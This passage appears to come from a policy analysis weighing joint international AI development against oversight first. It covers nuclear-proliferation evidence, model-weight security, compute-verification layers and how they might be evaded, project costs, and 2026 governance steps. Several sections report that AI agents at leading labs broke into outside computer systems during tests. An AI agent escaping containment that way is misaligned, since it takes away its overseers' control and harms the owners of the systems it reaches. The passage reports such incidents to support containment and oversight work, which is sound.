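Once Brown and Kaplow included IAEA projects, neither Fuhrmann's nor Kroenig's measure of help between states had a significant effect. This does not refute the earlier studies, because Brown and Kaplow's data start too late to include the help that China and Israel received. They also studied whether a state had a weapons programme, while Kroenig studied whether it obtained a bomb.

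Governments that already want weapons may also ask for more help with nuclear fuel. To test this, Brown and Kaplow checked whether projects from three years earlier predicted weapons programmes. The projects still predicted whether a state would start a programme, but only with weak statistical significance, and they did not predict whether a state would continue one it already had. Brown and Kaplow concluded that the help probably encouraged some states to start programmes, and that states with existing programmes also sought it out.

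Their account of how the IAEA approved projects matters for any AI agency that would both share technology and police it, as Belfield's would. Former officials told them that before 2005 the agency's safeguards department reviewed projects only after the fact. When one safeguards official marked several projects as risky, the reviewers were stunned, because nobody had flagged anything before. The United States examined 1,565 projects for proliferation risk between 1998 and 2006, and only 3% came with any description beyond a title. States had founded the inspectorate long before these projects began, but the inspectors had little say over the technical assistance.

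### Why energy programmes look safer

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked whether states that build power reactors go on to seek nuclear weapons. In his data for 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor operating or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% in other countries. That is about four starts in the first group and 11 in the second, so one or two countries can change the result.

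Miller then ran nine logistic regressions with different measures of energy programmes and different controls. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant at the 95% level, and seven were negative. One of the two positive estimates, which adjusted for economic and industrial capacity, was that countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons. Industrial capacity itself multiplied the odds by about seven.

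Miller also compared states that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea is counted as having had an energy programme, the figures are five of ten and two of seven. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. They count against a very strong link between nuclear energy and weapons, but could easily have missed a moderate one.

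Miller's explanation is political. A power reactor is easy to see and usually comes with inspections, so a state that uses one as cover for a weapons programme is more likely to be caught. A secret weapons programme may be easier to hide without a reactor. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, partly because American analysts expected it to need another reactor. A country with an energy programme also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type, so a country that broke the rules could lose its fuel supply.

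This helps reconcile Miller's results with Kroenig's. A country that imports reactor fuel depends on its suppliers, while a country with its own enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material without anyone's permission. Miller's results conflict more directly with Fuhrmann's, but the two measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

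Using an AI model over the internet is like importing nuclear fuel, while having a copy of its weights and the knowledge to train a successor is like having an enrichment plant. The nuclear evidence gives much more reason to worry about the second. A joint project whose members all send engineers to work on training would share this more dangerous kind of capability.

### Who received help, and under what rules

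These effects are hard to measure because governments choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that suppliers of civilian technology favour their allies, the enemies of their enemies, and democracies. Kroenig found that states were more likely to give sensitive help to a country with which they shared an enemy. Such a country has its own reasons to want a bomb and might have built one without help.

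Kroenig's data show how large this selection effect could be. Recipients were in a lasting rivalry in 76% of the years observed, compared with 27% for other states. He therefore matched recipients with similar non-recipients, which narrowed the gap to 77% versus 74%. The estimated effect of sensitive help then rose to more than 1,200%.

Matching cannot correct for things that nobody measured, such as a secret decision to build a bomb before asking for help. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests, help it would probably not have given a country that wanted only electricity. In such cases, the earlier decision to build a bomb leads to both the help and the weapon. An AI coalition would select its partners differently. It might avoid the worst risks by choosing states it trusted, but it would also choose states with strong technology industries,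 which could make the most of anything they learned.

None of these studies tests whether help is less dangerous when inspections are in place first. Kroenig recorded whether a state had ever received sensitive help, regardless of the conditions attached. Brown and Kaplow included NPT membership and found no significant effect, but they caution that states choose whether to join. Miller left membership out of his main models because it might be one way an energy programme leads to weapons, and adding it did not change his results much.

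Kroenig lists 12 states that received sensitive nuclear help. China and Israel first received it before the NPT came into force in 1970, and both built weapons. Of the ten that first received it later, only Pakistan and North Korea had built weapons by 2006. This fits the view that rules should come first, but the comparison is rough. The suppliers of China and Israel knew they were helping with weapons, and the treaty's start date does not show whether inspectors visited any particular plant. With so few recipients, a difference in motives could explain the whole pattern.

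Miller provides somewhat better evidence on conditions. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities in return for exports, and the group of main supplier states adopted the same rule in 1992. Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons largely to such policies. His argument supports attaching rules to shared technology, but suppliers added some of the strictest rules after decades of trade, so the nuclear record is not a clear example of either order.

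### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Urenco shows how a joint project can leak even when its founders are friendly and have agreed on rules. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo to enrich uranium together using gas centrifuges. The treaty restricted the project to peaceful purposes, provided for safeguards on nuclear material, and required the partners to protect classified information.

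In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked directly for Urenco, but in late 1974 FDO had him help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, and he spent 16 days at the Almelo site. After colleagues and officials became suspicious of him, FDO moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

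Pooling made the loss worse. Pakistan's first centrifuge drew on a Dutch design, which Khan might have obtained from a purely national programme. Its more advanced successor drew on a German design that he saw in the Netherlands because the partners were sharing their work. Joint-first supporters can fairly point out that Urenco may also have prevented some proliferation by giving West Germany a reason not to build its own enrichment industry, though that benefit would not have reassured India, whose rival got the designs.

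The rules then in force did little to prevent the theft. The NPT bound governments, and Pakistan had not signed it. The Netherlands ratified it only in May 1975. Safeguards inspectors looked for missing uranium, but Khan did not take any. In September 1974 a committee of exporting states published a list of equipment that should trigger safeguards, but the list was vague about individual components, and Pakistan later bought many of these from European companies. Urenco's security rules were the most relevant, and they failed at a subcontractor.

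The case therefore gives oversight-first less support than it first seems. International rules existed before Khan saw the German design, but they covered materials and governments, not employees with access to documents. An AI agency that only counted chips could miss the same kind of leak. The founders of a joint project would need to apply their strictest security to every contractor before sharing anything, whether or not other countries had agreed on rules.

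Like centrifuge designs, the design of a plant for extracting plutonium spread from a joint project. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, notes that North Korea's plant follows the design of Eurochemic, a European joint plant in Belgium. Much of that design was public, so North Korea did not need to steal it.

### How well developers protect their models

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, each based on the attackers it should probably stop. They also estimated roughly how much each kind of attacker could spend on one operation.

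| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Budget for one operation, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | $1 billion |

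Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. Companies have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its most capable model, intended to stop most non-state attackers. Anthropic set this standard and assessed itself against it, so the result does not translate directly into a RAND level. The protections were not intended to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and these attackers would matter most to a joint project. Khan, a contractor, was an insider, and foreign intelligence services would probably make the project a top priority.

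One of Anthropic's protections was a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take almost three years. One advantage of consolidation is that a shared facility could enforce such a limit at a few exits instead of at every company's data centres.

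Governments could also help a joint project move towards SL4 or SL5, levels at which Belfield expects developers to need support from intelligence and security agencies. Each partner would then have to trust the others' background checks, or let the others investigate its citizens. Limiting access to the weights to a smaller group would make the weights safer, but members excluded from that group would have to take more of the project's work on trust. Splitting the key to the stored weights among the founders would protect the stored copy but would not make the staff more trustworthy.

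### Theft, leaked methods and imitation

Weights are the easiest part of a model to guard, because they are large and people rarely need to move them. A thief who gets them has a finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

Training methods are much harder to protect. An engineer can remember which data mixture or change to the training procedure worked, then take a job elsewhere. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this. The new employer would still need the chips and staff to train a model, so control of the chip supply matters more here than security at the original site. Brundage considers dividing knowledge of the methods among the staff. This would help, but it might also slow the project's research and make it harder for member states to understand what they were building.

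Developers can imitate a rival without breaching its security. A developer can put many questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. It may also try something for the first time simply because a rival has shown that it can be done. A joint project could reduce imitation by keeping its models inside the facility, but members would then get few of the benefits they joined for. It could instead offer access over the internet, monitor customers for distillation, and accept that some attempts would succeed.

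This makes the first calculation in favour of consolidation too optimistic. Merging five companies into one project reduces the number of places where weights can be stolen, but it also exposes staff to all five companies' methods. If some staff leave for developers outside the coalition, those developers may learn more than they could have from any single company's former employees.

### The short lead over open models

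Dangerous capability can also spread without help from the leading companies. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

This figure is a problem for a joint project that pools the leading closed developers and leaves others free to continue. Even if nobody stole its weights, outsiders would have an open model of similar general ability about four months later. If the project paused for six months while open developers kept their usual pace, it would end the pause about two months behind. A pause would probably slow the open developers too, since they learn from what the leaders release, but nobody knows by how much. To gain the time that MacAskill and Brundage want, the project would have to lengthen its lead considerably, deny chips to open developers,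 or persuade them to join.

The last of these would be difficult for an alliance led by the United States, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. Oversight-first has an advantage here if China joins, because a common ceiling would also bind developers outside an allied laboratory. But a regime that covered only the largest companies at first and added others a few years later would be too slow. The rules would have to cover developers of open models from the start and apply before release, since inspectors could not recall published weights.

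The four-month lag describes general capability, so open models might take more or less time than that to catch up on a particular dangerous skill. The lag might also change as training becomes more expensive, or if governments further restrict chip exports. A treaty or a joint laboratory might take several years to set up, and neither camp should rely on the lag staying at four months for that long.

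### When the model itself gets out

Security levels rate how well a developer can stop people from stealing a model, not how well it can contain the model itself. In 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories reached computer systems outside the laboratories running them. These laboratories were well funded and worked within their own facilities, so moving development into one place would not by itself have prevented the incidents.

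The founders could design a shared site for better containment, for instance by keeping it offline like MAGIC's. But developers increasingly train and test agents on tasks that involve other software and websites, and a project selling useful agents would be under pressure to connect them to the internet. A kill switch would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time to use it.

A joint project that began before any general rules existed would have to write its own containment standard and judge whether it had met it, while its members waited for results. An oversight body could set the standard first and have someone other than the developer test the facility before a large training run. The project's founders could get much the same protection by giving an independent inspector the power to delay their first run, but they would have to agree to this before they had invested too much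 to accept a delay.

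## How soon each could be built: verification tools and project costs

Before inspectors can delay a training run, they have to know that someone is preparing one. Supporters of a joint project say the tools for detecting such preparations are years away, and that states should build a joint laboratory in the meantime. Supporters of oversight reply that a laboratory able to keep up with the leading companies would cost more than governments are willing to pay. The strength of each claim depends on how strict the oversight rule is and how close to the frontier the laboratory has to be.

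### What inspectors have to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and three others, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's chips did the work it declared, and that the resulting models pass any tests the agreement requires. They also have to rule out undeclared work, which could take place in a known data centre with gaps in its records or at an unreported site. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude most university research.

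To deal with hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because a secret data centre may be hard to spot and several small ones can train a model together over a network. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them afterwards. The approach is weakest for chips already sold, because a state could leave some of them out of its first declaration.

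Even at a declared site, the records have to be almost complete if the limit on training is low. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, the rest would allow about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than 15 times the limit in the MAGIC proposal. To rule out a violation, they would have to account for about 99.7%. The data centre could not exceed MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations in 90 days even if every chip worked on the same model. A higher limit is much easier to check, but it also allows more dangerous models.

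### Six layers of verification

Baker and his co-authors describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. A complete version of any one could in principle be enough by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep a secure log of their own work | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
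| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing took place | Inspectors also need a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Everyone who knows may be loyal to the project |
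| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Inspectors would combine the sensor readings with a partial rerun of the training. A developer would declare a training run and confidentially submit its code, data and snapshots of the model. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen parts on the trusted cluster and compare the results. If the declared runs accounted for only 70% of the computing estimated from power meter readings, the developer would have to explain the rest. A developer might try to hide an undeclared run by declaring deliberately wasteful code. Developing tests to detect such tricks is one of the problems researchers still have to solve.

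Baker and his co-authors think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Without much more research, states could probably get around the three technical layers. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and outlines a plausible answer to every difficulty it identifies, but a national intelligence agency might still defeat a device that seems sound in theory.

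Several layers would help if they fail for different reasons. If each independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would together catch it 78% of the time, and all six 95%. But a government that threatens its engineers' families would weaken interviews and whistleblowing alike, so the real improvement would be smaller. Baker and his co-authors suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the US defence research agency, could fund the missing work. Companies could volunteer for pilot projects, and outside experts could try to break the results.

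### Inspectors in place of new technology

Some checks could begin before this research is finished. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. As soon as the state let them in, inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Remote location checks like those in Belfield's plan would not require a visit and might reveal only a chip's general location, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies.

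Another option is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot contribute much to a large training run. Suppose 128 chips together produce 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At four bytes per token, they need to send 0.4 megabytes per second. To help train a model with a trillion parameters, they might need to send two terabytes after every training step, which would take about 58 days at that rate. Developers can compress this data or send it less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough and that inspectors would not have to see any code.

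They also favour attaching a secure processor to each chip, which could compare the contents of its memory with the declared work. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they expected the great majority of the methods they studied to need years of research. Some tasks, such as tracking existing chips and building data centres that both sides trust, have to start especially early.

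The joint-first camp is therefore right that a precise and discreet system is not ready, but inspections could begin without one. The available methods are intrusive, so they raise the secrecy problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors could verify a halt to large training runs fairly soon by restricting the links between chips. A rule against dangerous capabilities would take longer to verify because the science of testing models is still immature.

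### What a competitive laboratory would cost

The best-known cost estimate for the joint project is €30 to 35 billion over three years. It comes from *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' first report on the idea, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. They wanted Europe to match the leading companies' computing infrastructure by 2026, and itemised a budget of €31.5 billion.

| Item | Assumption | Cost in € billion |
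|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | Markups of 28% and 15% on the chips | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at 14 million per megawatt | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
| Other operations | Maintenance and governance | 1 |

The assumptions behind the estimate imply only about €0.9 billion for electricity and at least €5.6 billion for the connections, so these two discrepancies roughly cancel out. The staff costs may be too low, since leading companies offer top researchers millions in shares. Paying 100 researchers an extra €10 million a year each would add €3 billion over three years.

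*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets no total budget but projects the cost of the world's most expensive training run and computing cluster.

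| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are extrapolated from past trends and could be far too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

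Critics often compare such budgets with what American companies spend. After first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year. Much of that is not comparable, because it covers four companies and includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve cloud customers and run finished models. But it leaves out salaries and electricity, which the Centre's budget includes.

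The part of the Centre's budget comparable to the companies' investment is the €24.5 billion for chips, connections and buildings. At $1.15 to the euro, this is about $28 billion, or $9.4 billion a year. The four companies plan to invest an average of $181 billion each, so the Centre would invest about 5% as much as one of them. The companies' total does not show how much would go to frontier training. If a fifth did, the average company would still spend almost four times as much on it as the Centre.

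The price of a leading cluster is a better test. On the memo's projections, $28 billion would pay for the leading clusters of both 2026 and 2027, with about $12 billion left over. A group of rich countries could therefore afford to reach the frontier once. Staying there would be harder, because the projected cost of a leading cluster rises 1.9-fold each year. A laboratory that started two years late would need about 3.6 times as much to reach the same position. Reddel and Pataki make the same general point in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, arguing that catching up costs more the longer Europe waits.

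This comparison applies to a new laboratory. A merger of the existing developers would begin with their chips and staff, so it would not have to catch up. It would mainly require money to compensate shareholders and political effort to get the companies to agree.

### Whether a trailing laboratory is worth having

Critics of a new laboratory say that without a pause, it would always be behind the companies, which would keep training better models while its founders hired staff and built data centres. They also say that if it did catch up, it would make the race closer. These objections cannot both apply fully at the same time, because a laboratory a year behind the leaders would put little pressure on them. Such a laboratory could still spread dangerous capability by publishing its models or methods.

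Segerie made the first objection in a mid-2026 post, but he had been one of the memo's 29 authors in November 2025. He may have changed his mind, or he may value such a project for reasons other than preventing a catastrophe. The memo's main argument is that countries without their own frontier models will have to either depend on foreign systems or avoid them and fall behind.

Governments have become more worried about this dependence. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to the most advanced technologies over the previous year. A government might reasonably prefer a slightly older model it controls to a better one that a foreign supplier could withdraw.

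According to the memo, only frontier-competitive capabilities would protect members from the two dangers, which weakens this argument. Even with those capabilities, the partnership would depend on American chips. Free open models are a cheaper alternative, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that licences can restrict their use and that security agencies may stop companies from releasing future ones.

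They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left long ago to work for American companies and might not want to return.

A second argument is that a public laboratory could work on trustworthy AI. Juijn and colleagues want it to pursue three to ten research programmes instead of copying the American companies. One might look for designs that engineers can prove safe, and another might study what happens inside a trained model. This is the best safety argument for the laboratory, since competing companies have little reason to fund slow and uncertain research. Juijn and colleagues say the laboratory would need many chips, both to run these programmes in parallel and to attract good researchers. But a new method might also make models more capable, and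 the companies could use it to speed up their own development.

The third argument, from Abecassis and colleagues, is that a partnership could strengthen its members' position in negotiations even if it did not lead the field. It would at least give governments staff who understood frontier training, and some of them could later become inspectors. But the US government is unlikely to make large concessions for access to models worse than its own. Threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, as MacAskill suggests, would probably have more effect, and European governments could do that without building a laboratory.

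In its January 2025 blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations called it defeatist to conclude from American spending that Europe cannot compete. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with relatively few resources. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a laboratory can come close to the leaders cheaply, but it does not show that one could gain the large lead that Brundage and MacAskill rely on.

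### Europe's Frontier AI Initiative

European governments have begun on a much smaller scale. The European Commission announced its Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it that November, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance. The Commission planned to begin by asking companies and academics how to structure the initiative, and scheduled the first meeting of an expert forum for April 2026.

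The Commission has also run a competition, announced in *Turning strategy into action* (European Commission, 2026), to train one large European model. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The consortium will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages.

The winner can use up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to Key4biz's *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in that network in 2024, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has since added 24,000. The winner's share would be about 1,400 chips, which could carry out roughly 1.8 × 10^25 operations in a year at the H100 rate. That is about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

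Seven countries went further on 2 December 2026, when they and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the initial resources at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* says some of the private contribution will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The Centre's plan called for 400,000 chips, counting two per superchip.

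The laboratory would study models of the physical world and new methods of learning, and plans to start work in the second quarter of 2027. A modest joint laboratory can therefore open fairly quickly. But EFAI would not consolidate frontier development, because its founders also want to support Europe's existing AI companies.

The EU also plans seven AI gigafactories, whose chips Abecassis and colleagues hoped to use. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the Commission is mobilising about €30 billion for them. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 of the 27 member states had promised about €3 billion in total. Member states must at least match the EU's own contribution, so these promises would support at most €6 billion of public money. If the total is €30 billion, private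 investors would have to provide at least €24 billion. They will want paying customers, so a joint project might have to rent time on the chips like any other user.

### Developing verification together

States could also start with joint research on verification. Both orders need verification, because a joint project with an exclusivity clause has to check its own members. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1988. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred both from underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. But the United States had not ratified the treaty and accused the Soviet Union of breaking it, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushed it. The Soviets preferred seismometers, which can work from much farther away.

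In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada that August and in Soviet Kazakhstan that September, and they compared both methods. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December.

American and Chinese engineers could run a comparable experiment with AI by guarding a small cluster together. One team would try to hide a training run while the other tried to find it, and then they would switch roles. Older chips and a model with no commercial value would limit what either side had to reveal. At the Centre's prices, 1,000 GB200 superchips and their connections would cost about €93 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a competitive laboratory. The cluster would also give the two countries some practice running a facility together.

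The precedent applies only partly to AI, because the superpowers had already agreed on the limit they were trying to verify, whereas states have no agreed ceiling on AI training. The experiment also came 14 years after they signed the treaty, and the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test two months before the treaty took effect. Each side might learn from an AI experiment how to evade the other's instruments, and a government that did not want limits could use the research as an excuse for delay. To reduce the risk of delay, the two governments could set a date for the results and agree in advance on a provisional limit to test the instruments against.

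## What governments and companies have started with

By December 2026, governments and AI companies had taken several steps towards international control of AI. Nearly all of these cost less than building a competitive laboratory or a working system of inspections. Their choices are some evidence of whether they would accept joint development first or oversight first. The table sorts the main steps by type and shows who has committed to what. None of these steps legally limits frontier training.

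| Step | Type | Who is committed, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for testing frontier models, November 2023 | Standards | Governments and companies, by a joint statement |
| Call led by Finland and Norway, September 2026 | Standards and a possible oversight body | Nobody |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies, September 2026 | Verification | Some companies, by their own promise |
| US-China incident channel and talks, September 2026 | Dialogue | Two governments, by political agreement |
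| White House accord, September 2026 | Standards and audits | Six companies, by a voluntary promise |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Standards and an incident registry | Nobody |
| EFAI laboratory, December 2026 | Joint development | Its founders, by pledges of money and chip time |

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal at the United Nations. Stubb's office published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory tests before they deploy a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could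 set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, so the signatories were 20 countries and the Commission. Segerie's figure of 22 countries is the number of leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries a day after the launch, perhaps by subtracting only the Commission from 22. The statement stayed open to others, and more than 30 countries had signed by 13 October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

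The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the launch list. The list included only four of the nine countries MacAskill picks as founders of a joint project (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) and only one of the five Belfield needs for his chip agreement (the Netherlands). Most of the countries best able to stop frontier training or withhold chips were therefore missing from it, and those that signed would give up little under the rules they asked for.

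Stubb and Støre had made the call easy to sign. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown. Stubb said he would personally like a UN body modelled on the IAEA, but he left its form open so that doubts about the UN would not deter governments. He wants the United States and China to join eventually. Britain may take up the subject separately. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

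The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds. An institution that convened states when a threshold was reached would resemble Forethought's proposed convention, except that nobody has promised to pause while the states meet.

### Containment, incidents and punishment

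Mandatory testing alone would not have prevented the incidents that prompted the call, because AI agents broke into outside systems during developers' tests. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed rules for the testing itself. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks. The scientists want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on formal oversight.

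A containment standard is easier to check than most red lines, because an inspector can learn a good deal about whether a test system has an outside connection without seeing how the model was trained. It would be as useful for a joint laboratory as for a company, so governments could agree on it before deciding whether joint development or international oversight should come first. But the standard would not limit how capable a model could become.

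A registry works only if developers report their failures. The newsletter Regroup Playbook recommends the approach used in aviation, where pilots and airlines can report mistakes without fear that courts will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. But in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years, and that prison sentences for company heads or fines in the billions would soon end their irresponsible behaviour. Governments could combine the two approaches by punishing a company more severely for hiding an incident than for having one.

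Spielkamp would rely on existing laws against hacking and on European legislation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, although von der Leyen had signed the call for a possible new institution less than three weeks earlier. The Act generally requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that do not. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

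### What the companies have asked for and accepted

The heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly called for international oversight. At the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Altman and Hassabis wanted something like the IAEA, and Amodei wanted enforced red lines. In June 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in asking for an international watchdog (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Over the summer, Amodei backed a "global standards body" and Hassabis urged Washington to lead on shared international standards, according to Regroup Playbook.

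These requests differ in how much power they would give an international body. An agency like the IAEA would send inspectors into data centres, whereas a standards body might only publish tests for national regulators to use. If Washington led the work, American companies would have more influence over the standards than their Chinese competitors. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a joint government project as one of two options, but these later requests were for oversight.

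The companies' position seems to have changed quickly. After the September 2025 call for red lines, Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had consistently resisted third-party oversight and preferred non-binding commitments, which look responsible and leave them in control. Most of what the companies have accepted since then is still voluntary.

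*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then the industry would coordinate the pace of development, and global cooperation would come last. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Regroup Playbook reports that frontier companies have begun giving independent evaluators the same access as staff.

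Admitting evaluators to a company puts oversight first without requiring a government at the start. A company can do this without waiting for its rivals, and the evaluators would learn what a later inspectorate needs to look for. But the company can also remove them unless a law or contract stops it. The evaluators' value depends on whether they can report problems publicly and whether anyone has the power to act on them.

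The second step is harder because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law unless the government approved it. The third step would have to include China. If the American companies slowed down before China agreed to do the same, they would lose part of the lead that Washington might want to use in negotiations.

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

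On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The promises have no formal means of enforcement, according to Report, and they do not cover Chinese developers. Nvidia's signature could matter later because chip tracking would need its help, but designing chips that report their location is a much bigger commitment than hiring an auditor.

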